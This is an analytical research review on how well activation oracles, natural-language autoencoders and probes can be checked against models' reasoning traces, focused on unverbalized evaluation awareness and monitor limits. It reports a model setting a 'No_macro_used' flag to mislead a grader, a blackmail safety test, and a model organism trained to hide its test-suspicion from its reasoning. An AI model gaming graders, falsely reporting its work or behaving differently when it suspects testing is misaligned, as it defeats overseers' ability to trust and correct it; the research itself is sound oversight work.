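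These questions replaced the ones from LatentQA, which asked about details of a prompt. Bauer and colleagues suspected that activations often don't contain those details, so training on the LatentQA questions would reward guessing. Changing only this part of the training data raised the average score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is the score from guessing. No other single change to their recipe helped as much. False claims at first became more common. Bauer and colleagues attribute this to the oracle making more specific claims, which are easier to mark as false.

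The new questions may have a milder form of the old problem. Sonnet reads the trace but not the activations, so it cannot check whether the activations contain the answer to a question. When they don't, training again rewards the oracle for inventing a plausible answer. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

Bauer and colleagues also changed the task in which the oracle predicts nearby tokens, replacing web pages with the target's own traces. Predicting how a web page continues takes knowledge of the text more than knowledge of the target, because other people wrote the page, whereas the target wrote the traces itself. This is a good argument for the change, but the change alone raised the score only from 0.244 to 0.274.

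Like a final answer, the reasoning in a single run is only one of the ways the model might have continued. Suppose the model would check its result by rough estimation in six runs out of ten. A readout that mentions estimation matches the most likely next step, but grading it against one trace would count it wrong 40% of the time. Researchers could continue the trace many times from the same point and grade readouts only against the steps that recur. Boppana and colleagues point out that this resampling can require too much computation for very large models or very long traces.

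### Why is the model about to turn back?

In the backtracking experiment from *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli and colleagues used Qwen3-32B's written reasoning to judge the oracle's account of why the model was about to abandon a line of thought. They searched 2,000 reasoning traces for points where the model backtracked and the preceding text did not make the reason obvious. At each point, they asked the oracle whether the model was missing information, whether it was uncertain and whether it was considering alternatives, and asked it for specifics.

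In one example, the model reached a result of −4006 and then wrote, "Wait, but let me verify the last step again." The trace doesn't show why it rechecked. The model may have detected an error, or it may routinely check its last step. A grader must therefore guess the reason before judging whether the oracle named it correctly.

A vague answer can hardly fail such a test. In a separate sample of 77 readings from more varied problems, a Claude Opus judge rated 49.4% of the oracle's answers as vague or generic. In one of these, the oracle described the model as uncertain about the accuracy of its initial calculation, which fits almost any arithmetic trace where the model later checks its work.

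Jakkli and colleagues therefore counted only answers that were both correct and specific. They also removed the cases that could be guessed from the preceding text, which left roughly 100 of the 2,300 turning points. A result this small is hard to interpret, because a grader that wrongly passed one answer in 23 could produce it even if the oracle never read a reason from the activations.

The two text-only baselines do not settle this question because they probably underestimate how often guessing would succeed. Neither was given the rest of the model's reasoning, which the activations can reflect.

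In the follow-up with 15 edited traces, the oracle correctly changed its answer in eight, gave the same answer as before in five and switched to a wrong reason in two. The eight successes are ambiguous because they all repeated a nearby keyword. If the model turns back because of something it has just written, the same word will appear whether the oracle reads the model's reason accurately or only recovers the nearby text. Many other edits had failed because the model no longer turned back or did so for an unrelated reason, which shows that editing a trace can easily change the behaviour researchers meant to use as the answer key.

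The oracle looked better when it could choose among four possible reasons. It chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model that saw only the tokens at the reading point, such as a full stop and "Wait". But there were only 15 questions, so the difference is three answers, which could easily be due to chance. The 47% is also high for a model with so little information, since random guessing would give 25%, so the wording of the options may have given some answers away.

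The oracle may have done poorly on the open question partly because Jakkli and colleagues gave it activations from no more than about seven tokens. In Bauer and colleagues' test with longer stretches of activations, the original oracle for Qwen3-8B needed about 20 tokens to match Qwen3-8B, which had the full text. This is encouraging, but Qwen3-8B was a fairly weak baseline because it had no training in answering such questions. Even with 50 tokens, the oracle scored only 2.10 out of 5, and more tokens also give it much more text to recover. Bauer and colleagues also warn that language models are noisy judges of open-ended answers.

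### The same words after different problems

In the missing-information test, Jakkli and colleagues controlled for text inversion by keeping the words constant. An oracle that only recovers a bland phrase such as "That means we only need to" must give the same answer whether or not the preceding problem was complete.

The researchers used three conditions, with 54 phrases:

| Problem | Words at the reading point | Oracle reports missing information |
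|---|---|---|
| Complete | The model's own | 59% |
| Incomplete | The model's own | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the complete version | 57% |

With only the first two conditions, the oracle would have seemed to detect some of the gaps. The difference disappeared when the words were the same, so the 78% probably reflects the different words the model wrote when working on an incomplete problem. In the detailed results, the oracle never named the missing item, though the article's summary reports one success.

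A pass would not have shown that the oracle could tell from the activations that the model had recognised a gap. A model's activations at one token also carry information from earlier tokens, so the oracle might have recovered the original problem and detected the gap itself. Using identical words rules out the recovery of nearby text, but not of text further back. The oracle's failure is more striking because it apparently didn't manage even that.

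It is less clear that the oracle should have reported a gap, because the target may not have noticed that the problem lacks information. If it hadn't, "nothing is missing" would correctly describe the target's state, even though it is false about the problem. Jakkli and colleagues describe the model as visibly confused in its traces, but Bauer and colleagues, who adapted the test for their benchmark, say the target does not recognise the gap. Their problems may have been different, since they mention puzzles in the style of another benchmark, but their version needs a different answer key. An oracle that reports a gap the target missed is solving the problem itself, so it deserves no credit for reading the target's state.

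Researchers could use the traces to keep only the runs in which the model later writes, without prompting, that it lacks a particular measurement. The model might still recognize the gap only after the reading point, so they would need to take readings at several points and see whether reports of the gap become more common as the written remark approaches. In the third condition, the target also processed a copied phrase that it had not generated and that came from a run where nothing was missing. This may have weakened whatever sign of confusion its activations contained.

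### Reasoning that continues after the answer is settled

All of these tests rely on the trace being a reasonable guide to the model's state at the time. Boppana and colleagues help to show when that is justified by comparing probes, forced answers and a text monitor. Their monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and reported whether the model had indicated a final answer. It could reply "N/A", which discouraged it from solving the question itself.

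An ordinary linear probe on one token's activation was right at most 31.85% of the time on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Probes that learned to weight and combine the activations of all the tokens so far did far better. Boppana and colleagues report in a summary of the work that the best averaged 87.98% over the length of the traces. A verbalizer that gets a single activation from the middle of a trace may therefore miss an answer that can be read from several activations together.

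The researchers then compared how quickly the probe's accuracy and Gemini's accuracy rose along the trace. A difference near 0 between the two rates means the text reveals the answer about as fast as the activations come to contain it. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.012 on the graduate-level science questions and 0.417 on MMLU. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.227 and 0.435, so its traces were a less reliable guide than DeepSeek-R1's, even on the hard science questions.

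One MMLU question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave option B a probability above 90% before DeepSeek-R1 wrote anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence stayed the same. A readout from the start of this trace that described the model as settled on B would probably be accurate. A judge would mark it wrong if they compared it with the next paragraph, but right if they compared it with the final answer. Neither mark would show much about how well the readout described the model's internal state, because any capable model that recovered the question could have picked B.

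Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative, but they don't mean that the model is being deceptive. Training rewards correct answers, so the trace only has to be useful to the model. Checking an answer that is already 90% likely can also be sensible, and it sometimes helps. On a question about Python, the probe's confidence in option B had reached 90% when the model considered a difference between two versions of the language. The model then changed its answer, and the probe's prediction changed too.

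Words such as "Wait" are fairly good evidence of doubt, at least about a response as a whole. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout. About one step in 50 in those responses was a reconsideration, a sudden realisation or a backtrack, compared with about one in 22 in the other responses.

The timing is much less reliable. The researchers looked for jumps of at least 20% in the probe's confidence within ten steps of each such remark. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces, reconsiderations were twice as common after a jump as elsewhere, but the pattern did not hold on the science questions. In GPT-OSS's traces, the remarks tended to come before the jumps, and the results changed substantially with the size of the window. So in the backtracking experiments, if a readout from just before "Wait" describes the model as confident, the "Wait"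 alone does not show that the description is wrong.

### Does the answer depend on the written steps?

A trace can describe a sound calculation that has little to do with how the model reached its answer. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this by introducing an error into one step of a correct trace (for example, changing 15 × 2 = 30 to 15 × 2 = 32), deleting everything after that step and measuring how strongly the model still favoured the correct answer.

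Their measure starts from the margin, which is the model's raw score for the correct answer minus its score for the best alternative. They calculate how much of this margin the error removes:

loss = 100 × (margin with correct steps − margin with the error) / |margin with correct steps|

The paper also divides every margin by a constant for each model, but this cancels out. If an error reduces the margin from 4 to 2, the loss is 50. If the margin grows from 4 to 6.1, the loss is −52.5, which means the model favours the correct answer more strongly after the error.

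They tested three models with 6.7 to 9 billion parameters, using 100 problems per task. Two of the tasks were logic puzzles with made-up words ("Every wumpus is a zumpus") and arithmetic word problems. With intact reasoning, every model got at least 99% of both right. These were the average losses, taken from the paper's tables because its text swaps two of them:

| Model | Logic puzzles | Arithmetic |
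|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.6 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 84.3 | 96.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −52.5 | 61.5 |

All three models relied heavily on the written steps for arithmetic. On the logic puzzles, Gemma did better when its reasoning contained an error, so it presumably got the answer some other way. A readout that matched Gemma's written deduction perfectly would still miss whatever produced the answer.

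Ye and colleagues acknowledge that, because they delete the later steps, a small loss can mean either that the model ignores the altered step or that the earlier steps were already enough. Gemma's margin may have grown because the deletion shortened the reasoning, not because the model disregards what it writes.

The paper also reports a "reasoning horizon" at 70–85% of the way through the steps, beyond which steps have little effect or do harm. Its table supports this only loosely. The step with the greatest effect was between 63% and 100% of the way through, and for Llama and DeepSeek on the logic puzzles it was the last one. The large differences between models and tasks are better supported, and they suggest that researchers should test whether a particular model uses its trace on a particular task before they grade readouts against it.

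### When the reasoning gives 24 and the answer is 48

During training, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes alternated between two answers to the same problem. Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing" and includes a transcript in the model's system card, a report published with its release. The problem is to find the area of a triangle. The model repeatedly works out that the area is 24 but keeps writing 48. It writes that it is doing this by accident, suggests that a demon has possessed it, and writes that it will answer 48. The last line of working gives 24 again, but the final answer is 48.

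The correct answer to the problem is 24, but training had mistakenly rewarded 48. Anthropic concluded that the model had memorised the wrong answer. An attribution graph traced the 48 to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model processed the problem. An activation oracle, applied to a token in the problem statement, described a classic geometry problem and added that "the standard answer is 48".

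This readout matches the final answer but not the working or the correct answer. The oracle was describing an activation from before the model wrote any working, so the final answer is the better key here. A memorised answer should push the model towards 48 whatever it calculates later, and the model did answer 48 after writing 24 in its working. For an activation from the last line of working, where the model multiplies −12 by −2, the written 24 would be the better key, though an accurate readout at that point might well mention both numbers. The right key therefore depends on the token and on whether the readout describes what the model has calculated or what it is going to answer.

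Even the match with 48 could have come from the oracle's own weights. If the oracle came from a version of Opus 4.6 that had already memorised 48, it could have recognised the problem and produced the number from memory. The attribution graph does not have this weakness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later investigated the same behaviour with an NLA, but they already suspected memorisation, which made it easier to find.

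The model's remarks about accidents and demons can't serve as the answer key. The model correctly reports that something is interfering with its answer, but the cause was an incorrect label, which appears nowhere in the transcript. The behaviour seems mostly confined to training, as Anthropic did not see such distress in ordinary pilot use. Anthropic had seen the same thing with Opus 4.5, and its system card for the later Claude Mythos Preview also has a section on it.

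### Which claims can a trace check?

Traces are most reliable for checking claims about the topic, especially for exposing false ones. While Qwen3-32B was working out how many ways plates can go around a table, the oracle described arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". For a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, it mentioned fish in a pond. The trace shows that both descriptions are wrong, or at least describe nothing the model was visibly working on. A description deserves little credit for getting the topic right, because the topic can usually be inferred from the text near the activation.

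A trace can also confirm a claim about the next step, provided the step was hard to predict from the text and recurs when researchers continue the trace several times. It can likewise confirm a claim that the model has detected an error. If a readout indicates a lost minus sign and the model restores it two lines later, the correction is good evidence for the readout. If the model never mentions the error, its silence is much weaker evidence against the readout, because models don't write down everything they register. For example, Opus 4.6 processed the rigged tool's 492 and reported 491 without mentioning the conflict.

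Claims about motives are the hardest to check because a model can leave its motive out of what it writes. In a training transcript described by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a programming task without using macros. It used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The NLA's readouts described this as a trick to mislead whoever graded the task, but the model wrote nothing about a grader, so no statement in its output could confirm or refute that motive. The false variable gives the readouts some support, but anyone who saw it in the script might have suspected the same motive without them.

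Using a trace as the answer key can reward the wrong description. When Qwen3-32B followed a user's preference in the Scruples experiment, it wrote arguments for the preferred answer and never mentioned the user. A judge using those traces as the key would mark a readout wrong for naming the user's preference and right for repeating the model's stated arguments. Training on such traces could cause the same problem. If Sonnet writes a question about why the model favoured an answer and takes the reply from the trace, the oracle could learn to repeat the stated arguments instead of naming the user's preference.

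## What if the state never shows in behaviour?

A model can leave its motive out of its reasoning trace, but the motive may still affect its answer. A state that affects neither is harder to check from behaviour. Suppose a model suspects that a prompt is a test, doesn't mention it, and gives the same answer it would have given a real user. A readout that shows the suspicion may be right, but nothing the model writes can confirm or refute it.

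Researchers use "evaluation awareness" to mean a model's recognition that it is being tested, and call it "unverbalized" if the model doesn't mention it. Auditors care about it even when it seems to have no effect on one test, because it might change the result of the next.

In one of its tests, Anthropic checks whether Claude Opus 4.6 will blackmail an engineer named Kyle after learning that he is going to retire it and is having an affair. In one transcript Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined, Opus declined, and its reasoning never mentioned a test. But the NLA's readouts included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Opus may have declined because it suspected a test, or it might never blackmail anyone. Either explanation is compatible with Opus not mentioning a test.

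If suspicion never shows in a model's behaviour, a suspicious model and an unsuspicious one are equally likely to write any given text. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is then 1, so the text doesn't change the odds that the readout is right. Collecting more transcripts of the same kind doesn't help.

### Predicting how the readouts should move

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed conditions that should make the model more or less suspicious, then checked whether the readouts changed in the expected direction. They didn't try to confirm single readouts. Psychologists test questionnaires in a similar way. For example, a measure of anxiety should give higher scores just before an exam than a week after it.

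For each transcript, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses, excluding tool calls, and generated a readout for each. A language model graded every readout for signs that the target recognised a test, and one such readout was enough to flag the transcript. The grader was hard to design because many readouts describe a task's format without mentioning a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 readouts by hand and found 97% agreement with the grader.

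The researchers applied this measure to 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities, and to transcripts of ordinary use. It flagged 2 of 50 internal transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. They took this 4% as a rough noise floor. The measure flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. On a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, Anthropic reports signs that the model was aware of being tested 16% of the time, though it never said so.

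The researchers also steered Opus 4.6. They subtracted its activations on a control prompt from those on a matched prompt that announced a test, and added the resulting vector at every layer. On all six evaluations they tried, steering towards awareness raised the measure and steering away lowered it, including on MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the model didn't mention a test. An earlier audit had steered away from awareness on nine alignment evaluations. Six showed almost no awareness, either on the measure or in the model's own mentions of a test, even without steering. On the other three, both fell steadily as the steering grew stronger.

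Claude rewrote the user prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a GPQA question about identifying an organic compound became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several differences were within the noise.

These predictions would have failed if the readouts had mentioned tests at random, so the readouts evidently reflect something that differs between the conditions. It is less clear how much of it there is and whether it is a suspicion.

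### Direction without calibration

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that the measure moves in the same direction as the model's suspicion. A score of 20% doesn't mean that the model thinks a test is 20% likely, and they call the rule of flagging a transcript for any one of 50 readouts arbitrary. If each readout has a probability p of showing awareness, independently of the others, the share of flagged transcripts is

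flagged share = 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

A share of 16% then corresponds to a p of about 0.35%, or about one readout in 290, and the 4% noise floor corresponds to about 0.08%. With 200 tokens per transcript instead of 50, the same values of p would give shares of 50% and 15%. Readouts from one transcript are not really independent, but the example shows how strongly the percentages depend on the number of tokens.

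The formula also shows that the grader's false-alarm rate can't be inferred from its 97% agreement. If the grader wrongly flagged 3% of the readouts from ordinary conversations, the measure would flag 78% of those conversations. Its actual false-alarm rate must be far lower, so the hand-graded readouts were probably harder to judge than typical ones. The noise floor is also uncertain, because two cases out of 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%. A rate slightly above 5% in an evaluation may therefore not differ from the rate in ordinary use.

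The blackmail evaluation is the clearest sign that the NLA measure can miss awareness. It was the only evaluation on which Opus 4.6 mentioned a test in more than 5% of transcripts, and the NLA measure was lower than the rate of these mentions. The researchers point out that the responses ran to thousands of tokens and the mention took up only a small part of them. If a response had 3,000 tokens and the mention took up 30, a random sample of 50 tokens would miss the mention about 60% of the time.

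But the researchers also found that readouts from tokens right next to the mention did not express awareness, which random sampling can't explain. These are among the few places where we can check the readouts against the model's own words, and the NLA missed a suspicion the model was stating. Perhaps the suspicion was clearer at another layer, or the readouts had room only for more immediate features of the text. Either way, readouts that don't mention a test are weak evidence that the model suspects nothing.

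This also limits comparisons between evaluations, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend as the best use of the measure. Fifty tokens may cover much of a short answer but only a tiny part of a long agentic transcript, so a lower score on the long transcripts could reflect their length. Comparing the same evaluation before and after a realism edit is safer, provided the responses stay about the same length.

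### Would recognising benchmark-like text be enough?

Šekrst and Geld argue that the three manipulations do not show that the model believes it is being tested. A state that represents benchmark formatting, or just the artificiality of a prompt, would respond to them in the same way. This is clear for two of the manipulations, because evaluations look more like benchmarks than ordinary traffic does, and the realism edits remove much of that resemblance.

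The argument is less obvious for steering, because the two prompts used to make the vector differed in whether they announced a test, not in whether they resembled a benchmark. But a model that has learned about tests largely from benchmark questions may represent the two ideas in overlapping directions. The researchers also added the vector for "undergoing testing" at every layer, including the one the NLA describes, so the NLA may only have described what they added. The steering test therefore doesn't show that the NLA can detect a suspicion the model forms by itself.

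The grader was meant to exclude readouts that only describe a format, but that distinction is hard to draw. It counted "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as aware and a description of an Indian chemistry exam as not aware. A model could recognise a GPQA-style question without having any view about why someone had sent it.

For probes, there is direct evidence that format can pass for awareness. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B in the usual way, with benchmark questions as the examples of evaluation and real users' chats as the examples of deployment. She then tested them on two further sets. One consisted of user requests that another model had rewritten as benchmark questions, and the other of opening lines from a dialogue benchmark, which look like casual conversation. She also trained a second kind of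 probe on all four sets, so that format no longer gave away the label. These are the shares that each probe classified as evaluation:

| Prompts | Usual training | Training on all four sets |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual lines from a benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' chats | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had apparently learned to detect a rigid template. Rewriting users' requests in a formal academic tone, without the template, had almost no effect on the probe.

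The second probe's results look much better, but they don't establish that it detected a belief about being tested. It was trained on examples from all four sources, so it could have learned what dialogue-benchmark lines and rewritten chats look like. It also labelled every casual line from the dialogues as evaluation, though a single line like that gives a model little reason to suspect a test. Neither probe flagged any prompt from AdvBench or HarmBench, two well-known collections of harmful requests, even though researchers use both to test safety.

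The labels also record where a prompt came from, which may differ from what the model believes. If a real user sends a multiple-choice question with four lettered options, a model could reasonably suspect a test. A probe that classifies the prompt as an evaluation would then match the model's suspicion, even though it disagrees with the label. Devbunova's experiment shows that the usual probes follow format, but it can't show whether the model's suspicion does too.

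*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) raises the same problem for published scores. A prompt's surface form largely predicts whether it is an evaluation, so even a direction built to carry no information about evaluation recovers much of earlier probes' scores. An AUC well above 0.5 therefore means little until researchers compare it with the AUC of such a direction.

Format explains less about the NLA results on alignment tests, since the story about Kyle does not look like a multiple-choice question. The measure also stayed low on real conversations in the researchers' comparison traffic that were flagged for harmful content or jailbreak attempts, which resemble alignment tests in subject. These results are better explained by something closer to a sense that the scenario is contrived, which a model could have without believing that it is being tested.

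The verbalizer could also recover a few details of the Kyle story from an activation, recognise a typical safety test, and make the judgement itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that this is less likely with a single activation than with the whole transcript. Running a text-only baseline under the same three manipulations would show how much of the change such guessing could produce.

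### Giving the state a visible sign

Another approach is to train a model to signal that it suspects a test, using a sign unrelated to the test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3.5-27B in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. A model organism is a model trained to have a particular trait so that researchers can study it. This one adds the symbol § to its response when it recognises an evaluation, but mostly doesn't mention the evaluation in its reasoning.

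They first trained Qwen on 164,470 synthetic documents about a fictional company whose X100 models write § whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Qwen then used the symbol, but it also reasoned at length about whether to use it. The researchers had another language model remove those passages from the reasoning traces, then trained Qwen to prefer the edited versions. A judge found that the finished model mentioned the user's intention to test it in 0.3% of the reasoning examined, and remarked that a question looked like a test in 3.4%.

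The marker gives each response a label, which neither the model's silence nor the origin of a prompt can provide. Its value depends on whether it tracks suspicion. The table shows how often the organism wrote § when its system prompt identified it as an X100 model, and when another sentence told it that it was or was not being evaluated:

| Prompts | X100 only | Told it is a test | Told it is not |
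|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU exam questions | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| BBH reasoning tasks | 63.2% | 83.3% | 0.9% |
| HarmBench harmful requests | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| WildChat, real users' prompts | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |
| Simulated workplaces with a chance to do harm | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The last column is the best evidence that the marker reflects more than format, because one sentence almost eliminated the symbol even though the exam questions stayed the same. The increase on HarmBench is less informative because the training data included prompts that announced a capability evaluation.

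Without such a sentence, the marker reflects recognition of exam-like questions much better than suspicion of the person asking them. On prompts where the original Qwen had remarked that a question looked like a test, the organism wrote § 72.4% of the time, compared with 16.5% on other prompts. On prompts where Qwen had inferred that the user meant to test it, the rate was only 10.6%, compared with 23.7% elsewhere.

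The training may have caused this. Donnelly and colleagues kept only benchmark transcripts that contained § and WildChat transcripts that didn't, so the organism could do well by learning which kind of prompt calls for the symbol. It almost never used § in the simulated workplaces, which include situations like the one with Kyle, even when told it was being evaluated. Yet the original Qwen voiced suspicion of the user's intent in 13.5% of the traces from those scenarios. So the marker is least useful in safety tests like these, where auditors would worry most about an unspoken suspicion.

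The researchers then tested whether existing methods could predict the marker from activations recorded before it appeared. They built every method on the original Qwen, so none had any information about what § meant. They compared ten probes, an activation oracle and the Jacobian Lens, which uses an average of the later layers' effects to convert an activation into likely words. All three kinds of method worked best just before the model began to reason. These are the AUCs for the best version of each:

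| Prompts | Probe | Activation oracle | Jacobian Lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.794 | 0.562 | 0.821 |
| BBH | 0.850 | 0.716 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench, requests with added test cues | 0.512 | 0.702 | 0.657 |
| Triggers, tasks with signs of a test environment | 0.527 | 0.517 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.632 | 0.717 |

Even these medians overstate how well the methods work. On BBH, whether a prompt begins with "Answer" or "Make" predicts the marker with an AUC of 0.973, better than any of the methods in the table. Without BBH, the medians fall to 0.527 for the probe, 0.562 for the oracle and 0.657 for the Jacobian Lens. The researchers also chose the oracle's layer and question format using these same results. When they picked the best of the same 18 options for the original Qwen, without the oracle's training, its median was 0.580, so the training added little.

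The organism usually made the same choice about § when the researchers sampled it again on the same prompt, so the prompt largely determines that choice. This makes it less likely that the methods read the activations before any suspicion had formed. Reading later in the reasoning did not reliably help either, though the probes improved at some later points on BBH.

A problem with the marker itself is harder to rule out. Training may have taught the organism to write § directly in response to exam-like cues, without being in the state that the original Qwen is in when it suspects a test. Methods built on the original Qwen would then fail to predict the marker even if they could detect natural suspicion. The low scores show that these methods do not reliably predict this marker, but they are weaker evidence about unspoken suspicion in general. The experiment did not include an NLA, so it is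 not direct evidence for or against the NLA measure.

Donnelly and colleagues acknowledge that the state is no longer fully hidden once a symbol reveals it. They consider the organism an easy test because it relies on conspicuous cues. That makes the poor scores more discouraging, but a method that passed this test could still fail on a model whose behaviour gives no sign of its state.

### Making a silent model speak

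Steering might reveal an unspoken suspicion by pushing the model to voice it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, began with 16 pairs of short prompts. In one pair, for example, one prompt tells the model that it is talking to a real user, and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the difference in activations between paired prompts to get a probe direction for each of six open models. At the best layer, this direction separated WildChat prompts from prompts in the MASK honesty benchmark with an AUC above 0.7 in every model.

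The models rarely mentioned a test. The researchers sampled three responses to each of 1,000 MASK prompts and had GPT-5.4 rate them from 0, for no awareness, to 3, for adapting strategically to a test. At least 93.9% of each model's responses scored 0. The probe's scores for individual prompts had almost no relation to these ratings. The rank correlation never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value, and for four of the six models, random directions did at least as well.

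The lack of correlation leaves the probe unconfirmed, but it doesn't show that the probe failed to detect suspicion. If a model suspects a test but doesn't reveal this in its output, even a perfect detector would disagree with a judge who can only read that output. All of these prompts also came from one benchmark, so suspicion may have varied little between them.

Heidari and colleagues then added the probe direction to the activations of four of the models. With the strongest effective steering towards evaluation, the average rating rose by about 1.5 points for Qwen3-8B, 0.7 for Olmo3-7B and 0.2 for Olmo3-32B. The results for Qwen3-32B were irregular, and it produced empty responses at some settings. Steering away from evaluation did not consistently lower the ratings, but they were already close to zero.

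The direction can therefore cause a model to talk about being tested. The researchers steered only on MASK prompts, so their results don't show whether steering released a suspicion the model already had or created a new one. If the same steering made models talk about tests just as often in response to ordinary requests from WildChat, the words would probably have come from the added vector. A larger effect on MASK would suggest that steering had strengthened something already present, though the prompt format could still explain the difference.

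A direction that can produce a behaviour through steering may still be useless for detecting when the model will produce it unaided. In the marker experiment, Donnelly and colleagues built a direction from the same 16 pairs, and it predicted § with a median AUC of 0.485, no better than chance. Yet steering with it towards evaluation raised the rate of § on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering towards deployment cut it to 0.2%.

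### Asking the model afterwards

The easiest check is to ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was an evaluation. Models are often good at judging this. Devbunova reports that in earlier work frontier models classified transcripts as evaluation or deployment with an AUC of about 0.83, compared with an upper limit of about 0.92 for people.

That skill is also the problem, because the model can use it to work out an answer after the question arrives. By then it has the whole transcript and may combine clues that it had not put together while responding. The question also raises the possibility of a test. A "yes" therefore doesn't confirm a readout that described the model as suspicious partway through its response.

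Results from the UK AI Security Institute, which Donnelly and colleagues cite from Anthropic's system card, show that a model's answers about being evaluated can differ greatly from its spontaneous remarks. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 may have noticed more evaluations without mentioning them, or it may have noticed few at the time and been better at recognising them when asked.

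If the model answered truthfully when asked whether the conversation was a test, a "no" would be more informative than a "yes". A model that still believes the conversation was real, after reading all of it and considering the question, probably didn't suspect a test while it was responding. Follow-up questions could then help refute readouts that report suspicion, but not confirm them. Researchers could test the readouts by checking whether they report suspicion less often in transcripts that the model later judges to be real. They would need to compare transcripts from the same evaluation, because differences in format between evaluations could otherwise be enough to explain the result.

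However, the model may not answer truthfully. If it hid its suspicion during a test, it has the same reason to deny it afterwards. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that an NLA might report the suspicion even then, because its training rewards it for describing the activation as fully as possible. That is a reasonable hope, but the evidence so far doesn't test it. The NLA missed suspicion right next to the words in which Opus 4.6 openly expressed it, and a model concealing its suspicion would leave no such words to check the NLA's description against.

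## Is agreement with a trained probe a better check?

When a state never shows in what a model writes, researchers can still compare the verbalizer's readout with a probe. A probe can use the same activation as the verbalizer, so it helps determine whether the information was there at all, which a mismatch with behaviour leaves open. If a probe predicts a label much better than chance from activations it was not trained on, those activations contain information about the label, and a verbalizer that doesn't mention it has left out something it could have reported.

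Checking a verbalizer against a probe only works if both receive the same activation. The best probes in Boppana and colleagues' study combined the activations of every token in a reasoning trace. The success of a probe like that doesn't count against a verbalizer that received only one activation.

### Where the labels come from

Researchers usually need correct labels for hundreds or thousands of activations to train a probe. For a natural state, they normally take these labels from a behavioural proxy, such as whether the answer flipped, or from the origin of the prompt, as with the evaluation-awareness probes that mostly followed format. The probe then learns to predict the proxy, including any systematic errors in it, so comparing a readout with such a probe is partly another comparison with behaviour.

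An accurate probe may also rely on information that the target model never uses. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) cites a 2021 demonstration by Ravichander and colleagues that probes can very accurately predict properties a model doesn't need for its task. A probe can even do part of the computation itself. For example, a linear probe could learn to add two numbers that an activation represents along separate directions, even if the model never added them.

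### Patterns of agreement

On a yes-or-no question, at least two of the readout, the probe and the behaviour must agree, so there are only four patterns:

| Pattern | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | The activation contains the information and the readout reports it | All three follow the same cue in the text |
| Probe and behaviour agree, readout differs | The verbalizer omitted or misreported something | The probe relies on a correlate, such as the model's uncertainty |
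| Readout and probe agree, behaviour differs | The model has the state but didn't act on it | The readout and the probe share an error |
| Readout and behaviour agree, probe differs | The probe fails on this kind of input | The verbalizer guessed the behaviour from the text |

A single case can fall into any row by chance, so the patterns are informative only over many cases. The third row would interest auditors most, but a probe trained on behaviour is badly suited to finding such cases. If a user's opinion affects a model without changing its answer, the flip label is "no", so training makes the probe less likely to report the influence.

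Agreement between two methods is also worth less if they tend to make the same mistakes. In an invented example, a readout and a probe are each right 90% of the time about a yes-or-no label. If their errors are independent, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

When the description and the probe agree, they are right in 81 of 82 cases (about 99%). Agreement is therefore much stronger evidence than either method's result alone.

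If they instead agree 98% of the time, they must both be wrong in 9 cases out of 100, because each is wrong in 10 and they disagree in only 2. When they agree, they are right in 89 cases out of 98, or about 91% of the time, which is hardly better than the 90% from one method alone. Such high agreement points to a shared source of error, for example a cue in the prompt that misleads both.

The labels could also be wrong. If both methods were 99% accurate about the model's real state, with independent errors, they would agree 98% of the time. If the behavioural proxy mislabelled about 9% of the cases, each method would then appear to be only 90% accurate. The two explanations produce the same figures. Researchers could distinguish them by rerunning the target model many times on the prompts where both methods contradict the label, since some of those labels might reflect one unusual run.

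### Probes and monitors on reasoning traces

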